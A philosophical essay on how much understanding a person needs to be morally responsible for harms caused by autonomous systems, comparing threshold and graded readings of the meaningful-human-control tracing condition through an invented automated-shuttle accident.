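# How much understanding does responsibility for an autonomous system require? Threshold and graded readings

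## What must a person understand to be responsible for what an autonomous system does?

Autonomous systems are machines that act in the world without direct human control over each action. Self-driving cars are the best-known kind, but the term also covers weapons that pick their own targets, robots that help care-home residents out of their chairs, and elevators that learn an office building's traffic patterns. People still design these machines, decide where to use them and sometimes watch over them, so when one injures somebody, it is natural to look for a person who should answer for it. But perhaps nobody knew very well what the machine would do.

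In a leading proposal, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that people keep the kind of control that makes them responsible for a machine only if its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands it, or could, and who also understands that they are answerable for it. How much understanding this requires, and what follows when everyone involved has only some of it, remain open questions.

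### Responsibility and its two conditions

Responsibility here means a relation between a person and a past outcome that can make it fitting to blame or praise the person, or to demand an answer from them. It differs from responsibilities in the sense of duties, such as those a lawyer has to a client. Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone responsible for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are morally responsible for it, or at least that they are blameworthy.

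Blameworthiness is how much blame someone deserves. It depends on their responsibility, which duty they breached and how serious the wrong was. In the doctoral thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) separates responsibility from blameworthiness by first asking who, if anyone, a harm can be attributed to, and only then whether that person deserves blame, for instance because they handed a task to a machine for a purpose that did not justify the risk. Liability is what a person may have to pay or suffer because of an outcome, and it can differ from their degree of responsibility. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, strict liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge and intention. A bus company may therefore owe a passenger compensation for an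 accident that nobody would blame on it.

Most philosophers hold that a person must satisfy two conditions to be responsible for something. The control condition requires the right kind of influence over what happened, which someone carried off by the wind lacks. The epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or could reasonably have known, enough about what they were doing. Philosophers usually treat these conditions as separate, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, a few count the right knowledge as part of control.

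The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a button on the wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. To deserve blame, John might have to be aware of four things: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what its consequences may be, and that he could do something else instead. If he thinks the button is a light switch, he is not aware of what he is doing. Philosophers disagree about how specifically he must foresee the consequences. Some think he must have foreseen a broken arm, or something of exactly that kind, while others think it is enough that he foresaw that somebody might be harmed. Most versions of the requirement depend only on what he could reasonably have foreseen. If his employer gave him an operating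 booklet on his first day and he threw it away unread, he may be to blame for his ignorance, and most philosophers would then not accept it as a full excuse.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains why these conditions cause little difficulty with ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. The operating manual makes this division possible because it tells the operator what to expect, and so transfers control from the maker to the operator. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

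Matthias worries that machines which learn while in use break this arrangement. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, stores each picture with an estimate of how hard that ground was to cross, and uses those records to steer from then on. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sensible and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle was steering by data it had gathered only after landing. In a similar example, an elevator that has adapted to the traffic in its building leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker could not have predicted that particular failure, so in Matthias's view it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible for it. He calls such cases "responsibility gaps", because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take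 responsibility for them. In its simplest form, a responsibility gap is a harm for which no one is responsible, though some later writers also use the term when people are merely less responsible than seems warranted.

It is unclear whether the people in these stories know too little to be responsible. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote, on the grounds that even if 97 per cent of elevators run within 1 per cent of their best performance, the machine can still make an error. This is rather quick, because someone who knows how often a machine fails knows something that bears on whether to send it out at all, even if they cannot say which trip will go wrong. Matthias partly concedes the point elsewhere, when he allows that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning in the manual. He also writes that an operator with reduced control over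 a machine bears "less or no responsibility", but does not say when each applies.

### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer Matthias's worry with a theory from the debate on free will. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person can be responsible for an action without having been able to do otherwise, provided the person had what they call guidance control. The action has to come from a way of deciding, which they call a "mechanism", that is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own. A mechanism responds to reasons if, across a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to notice strong reasons to act differently and to act on them. An agoraphobic who sees that somebody in the street needs help, and still cannot go out, has a mechanism that fails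 this test. A mechanism is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which means believing, on suitable evidence, that their choices have effects in the world and that other people may fairly react to them because of those effects. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows what kind of procedure they are using, and cannot blame the coin afterwards. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, describes this as an account of the freedom that responsibility needs, not the knowledge it needs.

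In the Delft proposal, the machine is part of the mechanism through which people act. The proposal's name, meaningful human control, comes from the campaign over autonomous weapons, where it stood for the principle that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so stay morally responsible for them. Campaigners and diplomats agreed on the phrase more readily than on its meaning. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls nothing that matters, so being present is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, one for each half of guidance control.

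Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition is based on responsiveness to reasons. A system under meaningful human control must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software and hardware lies between the people and the effects. To do that, it must also respond to the right facts. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The relevant reasons can be those of someone other than the person at the controls. An automated car that follows the traffic rules, for example, is responding to the reasons of the public authority that made them.

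Ownership becomes the tracing condition, and here understanding comes in. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system there must be at least one of whom both of these clauses are true:

- (a) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system is capable of and what effects its use may have in the world.
- (b) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may direct "legitimate moral reactions" at them, given what the system does in the world and the part they themselves play in it.

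Clause (a) is mostly a matter of technical knowledge. Clause (b) is moral, and the word "legitimate" is important to its meaning. A programmer who expects angry letters after an accident, but thinks the anger would be misdirected, lacks the understanding that clause (b) describes. In both clauses, "in a position to" includes people who do not understand but could, and the definition does not specify how easily they must be able to.

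One person has to satisfy both clauses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, since they assume that the commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody is acting in bad faith, and together the programmers and commanders understand everything they need to. On the Delft account there is still a responsibility gap, because no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, find the same pattern in cars that can drive themselves part of the time. The manufacturer knows where the system fails and uses the terms and conditions to shift responsibility onto the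 driver, who accepts it but badly overestimates the car.

The condition is meant to prevent such accidents as much as to identify who is to blame for them. If someone along the chain knows what the machine cannot do and feels answerable for it, that person can step in beforehand and has a reason to do so. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to think about training and licensing as well as the machine.

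The tracing condition's name makes it easy to confuse with an older idea, also called tracing. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, illustrates the older idea with a drunk driver who runs over a pedestrian. The driver cannot meet the conditions for responsibility at the time, but did meet them earlier, when choosing to drink. Ordinary tracing leads back through one person's history to an earlier choice, whereas the tracing condition leads from a machine's behaviour to the understanding of any one of the people who made it or put it to use.

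### Three readings and an invented accident

Philosophers developed the control and epistemic conditions with people's own direct actions in mind. Porter observes that once a machine stands between the person and the harm, it is no longer clear how much understanding responsibility requires. There are three ways to read the requirement.

On the threshold reading, a person either understands enough to be responsible or is not responsible at all. On the graded reading, responsibility increases with understanding, so someone with partial understanding is partly responsible. The hybrid reading requires a minimum level of understanding, above which responsibility varies in degree.

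It is disputed whether the 2018 definition commits anyone to the first reading, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio already prefer to speak of the extent to which a system is under meaningful human control. The following invented case makes the readings easier to compare.

An automated shuttle hits and injures a cyclist at dusk. An engineer had tested the shuttle and found that it failed to detect 1 in 5,000 cyclists by day and 1 in 50 at dusk. The company had told the engineer that the shuttle would run only by day. A manager later extended its hours into the evening. The manager knew that a report on the shuttle listed "a low-light limitation" but did not read the report. On the evening of the accident, a remote supervisor was in charge of six shuttles and could stop any of them within four seconds of a warning. The company had told the supervisor that the shuttles detect cyclists.

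The engineer knew the most about the shuttle but was wrong about when it would be on the road. The manager, who made that decision, knew only that there was something to find out, much like John with his booklet. Only the supervisor could have stopped the shuttle that evening, but the supervisor relied on a false assurance, and a shuttle that fails to detect a cyclist may well give no warning. Which of the three is responsible for the cyclist's injuries, and how much?

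## Why read the tracing condition as a minimum that is either met or not?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never say whether the tracing condition is a minimum or a scale, but most of their wording suggests a minimum. They call it a "necessary condition" of meaningful human control, and necessary conditions normally either hold or fail. They ask for "at least one human agent" who satisfies it, so we must be able to say whether or not a given person does. They also ask for a "proper" understanding, so presumably some understanding is too poor to count.

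### The verdict on the programmers and commanders

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a weapon whose programmers know its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, and whose commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They conclude that there is "arguably a responsibility gap", because no agent satisfies the tracing condition. This is the best textual evidence for reading the condition as a minimum. Each group has much of what the condition requires, so someone who thought that partial understanding brings partial responsibility would probably call both groups partly responsible. The conclusion that there is a gap follows only if people who fall short of the condition have no responsibility, or too little to fill the gap.

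How much this proves depends on what they mean by a gap. They introduce the problem as one in which it becomes "more difficult, or impossible altogether" to hold military personnel responsible, so a gap could be either an absence of responsibility or a reduction in it. Other writers also use the term both ways. Veluwenkamp (2022), who wants to make the Delft proposal easier for designers to apply, describes responsibility gaps in his abstract as situations in which no moral agent is responsible, and in his introduction as situations in which responsibility is diminished. If a gap can be a mere reduction, the verdict could be correct even if the programmers and commanders were both somewhat responsible.

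Strictly, the tracing condition applies to systems. If nobody satisfies it, the system is not under meaningful human control. Someone may still be responsible for something the system does, unless this kind of control is the only way to become responsible. Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control in terms of responsibility. A system is under an agent's meaningful human control in a given context if the agent has the kind of control over it that makes the agent morally responsible. Meaningful human control then comes in degrees if responsibility does, so the definition cannot be used to show that responsibility is all-or-nothing.

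The requirement that one person satisfy both clauses rules out pooling what different people know, but it could fit a scale as well as a threshold. On a scale, a person's responsibility might be limited by whichever clause they satisfy less well. The programmers, who know the weapon thoroughly but barely feel answerable for it, would then be slightly responsible.

### Where the 2018 paper speaks of degrees

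Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do describe tracking in terms of degree. A system has to respond to the relevant human reasons on "a sufficient number of occasions". They add that, because machine-learning systems work with probabilities, somebody may in practice have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond to the facts. The required level can change with the setting. For example, a care robot should be more responsive to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. People can also make up for a machine's weakness by changing its surroundings, such as by giving automated cars a separate lane if they cannot cope with cyclists.

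All of these remarks concern how well the machine responds, not how well a person understands it. They also suit a threshold reading rather well, because in each case Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from something that varies and ask how much of it is enough. On tracing, they come closest to a scale when they recommend education and training that would "improve the understanding" of these systems, but people can also improve towards a minimum.

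If there is a minimum, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say what it is. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous drone. The general should compare its range, accuracy and explosive power with those of weapons that people operate, and should know whether civilians may be nearby. The general should also consider whether the drone can comply with humanitarian law in that place, whether the mission may need closer supervision, whether the staff could switch the drone off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will do all this merely because official procedures require it. A general might well have a firm grasp of the drone's accuracy but only a vague idea of how secure its software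 is. The definition gives no way to decide whether that amounts to a proper understanding.

### A line for regulators

One reason to want a minimum is practical. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hope to give engineers and policy-makers requirements to design for, and a requirement is of little use if nobody can tell whether a design satisfies it. The diplomats who took up the phrase "meaningful human control" had a similar need. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for a 2016 United Nations weapons meeting, Roff and Richard Moyes report that people had mainly used the phrase for a threshold of control they considered necessary. Campaigners were calling for a ban on some autonomous weapons, and a ban has to classify each weapon as prohibited or permitted.

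Roff and Moyes leave open whether any fundamental threshold exists, and expect the choice of where to draw it to be political as well as technical. They also list what enhances human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the chance to intervene in time, and accountability. Most of these come in degrees. The user's information should cover the outcome they want, the technology and the context where it will operate. In the shuttle case, the engineer knew the technology very well but was wrong about the context.

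This is a good argument for setting a minimum in the rules on when people may use a machine, but a much weaker one about who is responsible after an accident. A driving examiner has to pass or fail each candidate, although driving skill varies continuously. Yet someone who fails the test, drives anyway and runs over a pedestrian is not excused by lack of skill. Similarly, a regulator could forbid a company to run a shuttle unless somebody there understands it to a fixed standard. If the company ran it regardless, people who fell below the standard might still be partly responsible for what happened.

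### People who cannot be blamed at all

Another argument is that some people are not candidates for blame at all. Nobody thinks that a baby is even slightly responsible for breaking a vase. The law draws a comparable line for trials. According to *The Competence of Criminal Defendants with Mental Retardation*, the United States Supreme Court noted in 1975 that a person may not be tried if they lack the capacity to understand the proceedings, consult a lawyer and help prepare a defence. If a defendant understands only part of the proceedings, the court still has to decide either that they can be tried or that they cannot.

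The legal rule is only an analogy, since it concerns fitness to stand trial and not responsibility for the act. A bigger problem is that the engineer, the manager and the supervisor would all pass any test of this kind. They are ordinary adults who can understand reasons and respond to blame, but they lack information about a particular shuttle. A minimum of general capacity does not show that there is also a minimum of specific knowledge. A graded reading can also account for John, who perhaps has no responsibility at all for Mary's broken arm if he innocently mistakes the treadmill button for a light switch. He knows nothing of what he is doing to her, so his responsibility would be at the zero point of the scale.

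### How a line can be drawn across a scale

Understanding varies in degree, but a condition based on it can still be either met or not, as John Rawls's idea of a range property shows. Something has a range property if it has some variable feature to a degree within a specified range. *The Problem of Basic Equality* (Kirby, 2024) illustrates this with length. Objects vary in length, but each either is or is not more than ten metres long, and an object of eleven metres has that property as fully as one of ninety. Rawls used the idea to explain how people with unequal abilities can have an equal claim to justice. On his account, anyone with a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of what is good in life is entitled to equal justice, and greater capacity brings no further entitlement.

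"Understanding the shuttle well enough" could be a range property in the same way. It has to be more than what Kirby calls a bare property, the property of having some feature to any degree at all. Understanding something about the shuttle is a bare property, and a defender of the graded reading can accept that responsibility requires it. The threshold reading needs a line above zero, with people below it who understand a fair amount and are still not responsible.

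The people closest to such a line pose a problem for it. Suppose two managers extend the hours of two identical shuttles. One has read that the shuttle "often misses cyclists in poor light" and the other that it "performs less well in poor light". If the line falls between them, one is responsible when a cyclist is hurt and the other is not, although they knew almost the same thing and made the same decision. People who judge whether patients can decide about their own treatment face the same problem, and *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* emphasises how much depends on that judgment. Any rule with a yes-or-no consequence will separate some people who are nearly alike, but this defends the line only where the consequence has to be yes or no.

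A better reply is that reaching the threshold only makes a person open to blame, and the amount of blame varies from there, as Fischer and Ravizza hold. The manager just above the threshold may then deserve very little blame, and the manager just below it none. That difference is easier to accept than the much larger one that would follow if reaching the threshold brought full responsibility.

That still leaves the question of why the line is where it is. Kirby points out that for any proposed range, one can propose a slightly wider or narrower one and ask what makes the difference. If a person must know a shuttle's failure rate to within a factor of ten, why not nine or eleven? Kirby also takes up what the philosopher Richard Arneson calls the "pressure of reason", the presumption that if having some of a feature matters so much morally, then having more of it should matter more, other things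 being equal. A good argument could defeat this presumption, but defenders of an all-or-nothing status have to supply that argument.

One way to supply it is to find a point on the scale at which something new appears. Kirby's example is Thomas Christiano's view that a being whose reasoning ability reaches a certain level can reflect on the norms that govern its conduct. For the shuttle, the natural point is where the manager knows enough to see a reason against running it in the evening. Information about sensors and software would not help the manager to avoid the accident until the manager reached that point, and could then have recognised the danger and decided differently.

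Kirby accepts that a line of this kind is not arbitrary, but he objects that the new ability also comes in degrees, so the same argument for grading responsibility applies again. If being able to recognise the danger makes the manager responsible, a manager who could have recognised it easily should be more responsible than one who could have done so only with effort. I think this is right, but it undermines only the threshold reading's claim that everyone above the line is equally responsible, not its claim that there is a line.

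The political philosopher Ian Carter also argues for equality above the threshold. He thinks that once people have enough agency to count as moral agents, respecting them means treating them as opaque, without measuring how much agency they have. He fears that measuring it might lead us to explain it away. Kirby answers with the legal defence of provocation, which reduces murder to manslaughter when the killer had suddenly lost self-control. The court examines the killer's state of mind, finds less control than usual, and still holds the killer responsible, though less culpable. Opacity seems even less attractive after an accident with a machine, because investigators need to find out what each person knew, and asking them is not disrespectful.

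### Competence and lines that move with the stakes

Medicine has long set a minimum level of understanding for patients' decisions. A patient's consent or refusal settles the matter only if the patient is competent to decide, but a competent patient's decision stands even if it is unwise. den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, lists the abilities involved: telling the options apart, understanding their main consequences, roughly estimating how likely these are, judging them by one's own values, and deciding accordingly. People have these abilities to different degrees, yet doctors and courts ask whether a patient is competent or not, because they need to know whose decision will stand.

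The threshold for competence is usually specific to a task, so someone may be competent to choose a diet but not to manage an estate. This carries over well to machines, since a manager could understand a shuttle well enough to run it by day but not in the evening. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* argues against the legal tradition of treating competence as all-or-nothing, and favours laws under which people keep the right to make some decisions but not others.

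Many writers also think the threshold should rise with the stakes. A patient who wants to stop life-sustaining treatment would have to meet a higher standard than one choosing between two similar antibiotics. In the words of an English court, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications. Of these, 22 supported a threshold that rises with risk, including work by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that it better balances patients' self-determination and their well-being. Another 12 supported a fixed threshold, with more evidence required that a patient meets it when the risk is high, and 7 accepted neither view. This level of support makes a rising threshold a respectable position but doesn't prove it right, and Berens and Kim note that most of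 the arguments for it rely on its intuitive appeal and practical merits.

Psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* described working in this way. In one case, an assessor had found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing was unable to decide for herself what to eat. A speech and language therapist then showed that some foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found her competent to decide.

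The best answer to the charge of arbitrariness is a threshold that moves with the stakes. Den Hartogh argues that a scale of ability never fixes a threshold by itself, and that we have to ask what the threshold is for. If its only purpose were to respect self-government, being able to tell the options apart and choose between them should be enough, and nobody could explain why doctors require more. If it also serves the patient's welfare, there is a reason to require more when a decision is more dangerous. The tracing condition is partly meant to prevent accidents, so the same reasoning suggests that the people in charge of a machine should understand more of it when it can do more harm. An elevator that sometimes strands an executive for half an hour requires less understanding than a shuttle on a public road. When the manager extended the shuttle's hours, the chance that it would fail to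 detect a given cyclist rose from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, and the standard of understanding should have risen too.

But a threshold of understanding that rises with the stakes works badly as a condition for blame. It protects a patient who falls below it, but it would excuse a manager who does. If people had to understand more before anyone could blame them for a more dangerous machine, those with a moderate understanding would escape blame where the harm was greatest. It makes more sense to raise the standard for being allowed to run the machine and leave the standard for blame where it is, or even lower it. When lives are at risk, a vague suspicion that something is wrong may be enough to oblige a person to find out more.

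If the required level of understanding varies with risk, it should still be set without regard to how things turned out. Mark Wicclair objected to variable thresholds in medicine because they seemed to make the same patient competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it. Den Hartogh replies that the risk belongs to the choice as a whole, whichever option the patient picks, so a patient who is not competent to refuse is not competent to accept either. By the same reasoning, the shuttle's manager needed just as much understanding on all the evenings when nobody was hurt.

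The medical analogy is weakest on the need for a threshold. A hospital needs a yes or a no because it must either follow the patient's decision or not. Blame after an accident can be divided between people and can vary in amount, so the main reason for a threshold in medicine doesn't apply here. Even in medicine, the threshold is in doubt. Berens and Kim count den Hartogh among the supporters of a threshold that moves with risk, but he recommends abandoning the yes-or-no notion of competence. In his view, someone who calls a patient "sufficiently competent" is reporting the result of weighing the patient's abilities against the risks, the importance of the choice to the patient and the intrusiveness of overruling it, and it would be clearer to discuss these things openly. The same may be true of "proper understanding". If we call the manager's understanding proper because we have already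 decided that the manager should answer for the accident, its being proper can't be our reason for that decision.

### Staying ignorant on purpose

A minimum also gives people a reason to stay below it. If the manager would be responsible after reading the report but not responsible at all otherwise, the manager's safest course is not to read it. The graded reading has a milder version of this problem, since a manager who knows less would be less responsible, but only a threshold lets someone avoid all responsibility by skipping one page.

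Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer this with the words "in the position to understand". The manager knew about the report and could have read it, and so satisfies clause (a) without having understood anything. They support this with a duty, described in van den Hoven's earlier work, to check a system before relying on it. Airliners, for example, have collision avoidance systems that can swerve away from another plane. Pilots normally defer to these systems in an emergency, but may override them in some circumstances, such as when the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs. A pilot should find out before the flight whether the equipment will allow them to do what they ought to do, or have somebody inspect it. A pilot who could have checked but didn't, and who later cannot prevent a collision because of how the system works, may be responsible because of the earlier failure.

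The duty has limits, because a pilot must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did something wrong and the pilot did not, responsibility may lie with that person. Designers and producers also have a duty not to make checking impossible or unduly difficult. This matters for the shuttle, because the company told the engineer there would be no evening service and told the supervisor that the shuttles detect cyclists. Neither chose to be ignorant. By giving out information this way, a company could keep each employee's understanding below the minimum, and a test based only on what each employee was in a position to know would not reveal this.

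How much someone must be able to find out, and how easily, is also a matter of degree. A report on one's desk, a report in an archive and a six-month training course all put understanding within reach in some sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need a fairly generous sense to deal with people who avoid learning things, but their weapons case needs a strict one. The commanders could presumably have asked for more training, and the programmers could have asked themselves whether people might fairly blame them. If that were enough to be in a position to understand, members of both groups would satisfy both clauses, and there would be no gap. The intended meaning is probably in between and covers what a person could learn with reasonable effort in their actual job. That is sensible, but it means the minimum contains a second threshold whose location is uncertain.

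With that meaning, the threshold reading gives a fairly definite answer about the manager. One report would probably have revealed the danger, and a person who extends a shuttle's hours can easily see that others may blame them for the result. The manager therefore satisfies both clauses, and there is no gap. The supervisor had only the company's assurance, probably with no means of checking it, and so does not meet the minimum. The engineer is harder to place. They knew how often the shuttle fails at dusk, but whether they were in a position to foresee the accident depends on how seriously they should have taken the chance that somebody would change the hours. The threshold reading still requires a yes or a no, and if the answer is no, the only one of the three who knew the figure of 1 in 50 has no responsibility at all.

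## How can responsibility come in degrees?

Anyone who would rather call the engineer partly responsible than not responsible at all has to explain what it is that varies.

Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, starts from the idea that some actions are free and others are not, but freedom also comes in degrees. In related work he describes three ways a person's connection to an outcome can be stronger or weaker. The causal dimension is how much the person's action contributed to the outcome. If it takes two bullets to kill a man and two assassins fire one each, each contributes to his death without fully causing it. The agential dimension is how freely the person acted. A kleptomaniac who steals a watch under compulsion causes the owner's loss but isn't responsible for it, because he had no control over what he did. The epistemic dimension is how closely the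 outcome is connected to what the person knew or could have foreseen. If lightning kills a dog during a walk in the park on a bright day, the owner's free decision to go out helped cause the death, but she could not reasonably have foreseen it.

Kaiserman distinguishes degrees of responsibility from blame and liability. In his view, a trolley operator who knowingly diverts a runaway trolley from a hundred people towards one is responsible for that one death, though she deserves praise. Liability differs from responsibility because it may depend on other people. Most people assume, for instance, that compensation must equal the victim's loss, so what one person owes depends on how responsible the others are. But according to Kaiserman, the manager's degree of responsibility depends on the manager, the accident and the relations between them, not on how responsible the engineer is.

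The engineer, the manager and the supervisor differ in what they contributed to the accident and in what they knew. They hardly differ in how freely they acted, since none was under compulsion and all could weigh reasons normally. But philosophers have worked out this agential dimension in the most detail, so their theories need some adapting to fit the shuttle case.

### A minimum with degrees above it

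*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) extends Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control to allow for degrees of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the tracing condition from the same account. In the paper's main example, Marcia has promised to pick you up from the airport and does not come. She has serious but not disabling depression, and she had trouble getting off the couch that day. Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films was on television. Coates and Swenson think that both are responsible, but that Marcia is less responsible and deserves less blame.

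They begin with Fischer and Ravizza's minimum for responsibility, which has two parts. The first, receptivity, requires the person to recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider could understand. Someone who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but not a price of $1,001 or $2,000, has not grasped what is wrong with $1,000. The second, reactivity, requires only that in at least one possible situation the person would act differently if given a sufficient reason to. Marcia meets both requirements. She admits she had good reason to come, and she sees the same kind of reason elsewhere, since she says she has been failing all her friends lately. Even in her depression, she would leave her apartment if it were on fire, or if a credible caller offered her a million dollars to go out for an hour.

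Thomas would leave for those reasons too, so the minimum does not distinguish them. Coates and Swenson therefore ask how different things would have had to be. They use possible worlds, or ways that everything might have been, which David Lewis and others ranked by overall similarity to the actual world. Similarity depends on more than the number of differences. A world in which a climber reaches the top of El Capitan in the ordinary way is closer to one in which he falls to his death than to one in which he slips and a local failure of gravity lifts him to the top.

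A person is more reactive, and more responsible, the closer the nearest possible world in which they act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Thomas would have gone to the airport if the film had been duller or he had felt slightly less lazy, while Marcia would have gone only for something like a fire or a fortune. Coates and Swenson also use this distance to explain the thought that it was harder for Marcia to keep her promise. The world in which she goes is further away, though the causal pressure on the two of them might have been equal.

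Kaiserman sees a problem with using distance in this way. For someone who simply loves cake, the nearest world in which they choose to refuse a slice may be remote, but they are no less able to refuse it. Similarly, if Thomas were so selfish that only a fire would get him off the couch, he would count as no more responsible than Marcia. Kaiserman suggests that Coates and Swenson could instead compare two distances, one to the nearest world in which the person chooses differently and one to the nearest world in which they also carry out that choice. For the cake-lover these distances are the same, so their ability to act on their choices is unimpaired. Since depression can affect the choice itself, Marcia's case needs a similar comparison between wanting to choose differently and choosing differently.

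### Recognising reasons and having information

Closeness does not explain every difference in responsibility. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store. Both would have refrained if they had noticed the security cameras, and a world with a more prominent camera is close by for each of them, so they are about equally reactive. Coates and Swenson say that Alexandra is less responsible because she is less receptive. Receptivity can vary in the range of reasons a person notices. A wine expert, for example, chooses a bottle by considerations that most people miss. Receptivity can also vary in how much sense a person's pattern of responses to reasons makes. Someone who balks at a $1,000 ticket but not at a $1,001 ticket is plainly irrational. A man with little money who balks at $1,000 but not at just over $500 is less plainly irrational, though his pattern is still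 rather hard to understand. Young teenagers have less experience of life than adults and tend to do worse in both respects.

Low receptivity does not always reduce responsibility. A bigot may be unable to see some reasons for treating people equally because he has spent years choosing to think hateful thoughts. If he could see those reasons well when he made those choices, Coates and Swenson do not think he is much less responsible now.

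Receptivity is a capacity rather than a body of information, though it sounds much like understanding. The supervisor would presumably have seen a failure rate of 1 in 50 as a strong reason not to trust the shuttle at dusk, but did not know the figure because nobody had supplied it. Coates and Swenson mention in a footnote that responsibility might also vary with how fully a person satisfies the epistemic condition, but they do not explore this.

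Coates and Swenson's example of the cameras suggests a way to fill the gap. Alexandra and Davis did not know about the cameras, but Coates and Swenson count a world in which the pair did know as close to the actual one. We could likewise ask how much would have had to change for each person in the shuttle case to know of the danger. The manager only had to open a report. For the supervisor to know, the company would have had to stop giving out a false assurance. Being "in a position to understand", the phrase used in the tracing condition, would then come in degrees.

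Closeness alone would still give some wrong answers. Kaiserman imagines a man, Alan, who breaks his diet by eating a slice of cake, unaware that an acquaintance has poisoned it and nearly confessed to him. Because she nearly confessed, the world in which he leaves the cake is much closer, but he is no better able to keep to his diet. Similarly, if a technician had almost told the supervisor about the failures at dusk, the supervisor would have come very close to knowing without being any more responsible. Responsibility should depend on how easily people could have found out by steps they could have taken themselves, such as reading a report or asking a question.

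### Difficulty and fair opportunity

Difficulty seems to affect praise and blame differently. Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, considers both. When doing the right thing is hard, people usually deserve less blame for failing and more praise for succeeding. If Marcia had dragged herself to the airport, most of us would have admired her for it more than we would have admired Thomas. So difficulty cannot simply reduce responsibility, since we would then expect it to reduce praise as well as blame.

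Brink and Nelkin (2013) argue in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* that it is unfair to blame people for doing wrong unless they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. That opportunity depends on what they call normative competence, the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. It also depends on situational control, which people can lose if, say, somebody threatens to hurt their family unless they drive a getaway car. Competence and control both vary in degree, so Brink and Nelkin conclude that responsibility does too. Competence and control may also interact. Adolescents are less able than adults to resist their friends, so the same peer pressure might partly excuse an adolescent but not an adult.

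Brink and Nelkin think that Fischer and Ravizza set the minimum for reactivity too low. An agoraphobic who would leave home only under an imminent threat of death meets it, because acting on a reason in one situation is enough. Fischer and Ravizza defend this by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that anyone who can act on a reason in one case can do so in any other. Brink and Nelkin see no reason to believe this about people with paralysing fears. Fischer and Ravizza also require a whole pattern of recognising reasons, and Brink and Nelkin ask why recognition would not be all of a piece too if reactivity were. They suggest that a responsible person must regularly recognise and act on sufficient reasons, and they deliberately leave "regularly" vague.

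Fair opportunity is a promising idea for the shuttle case because it can cover obstacles outside the person. Brink and Nelkin's examples include light too poor for someone to see that another person needs help. The company's false assurance was a similar obstacle for the supervisor, who had normal capacities but little chance to realise that the cyclist was in danger. The manager had a much better opportunity because he or she could have read the report.

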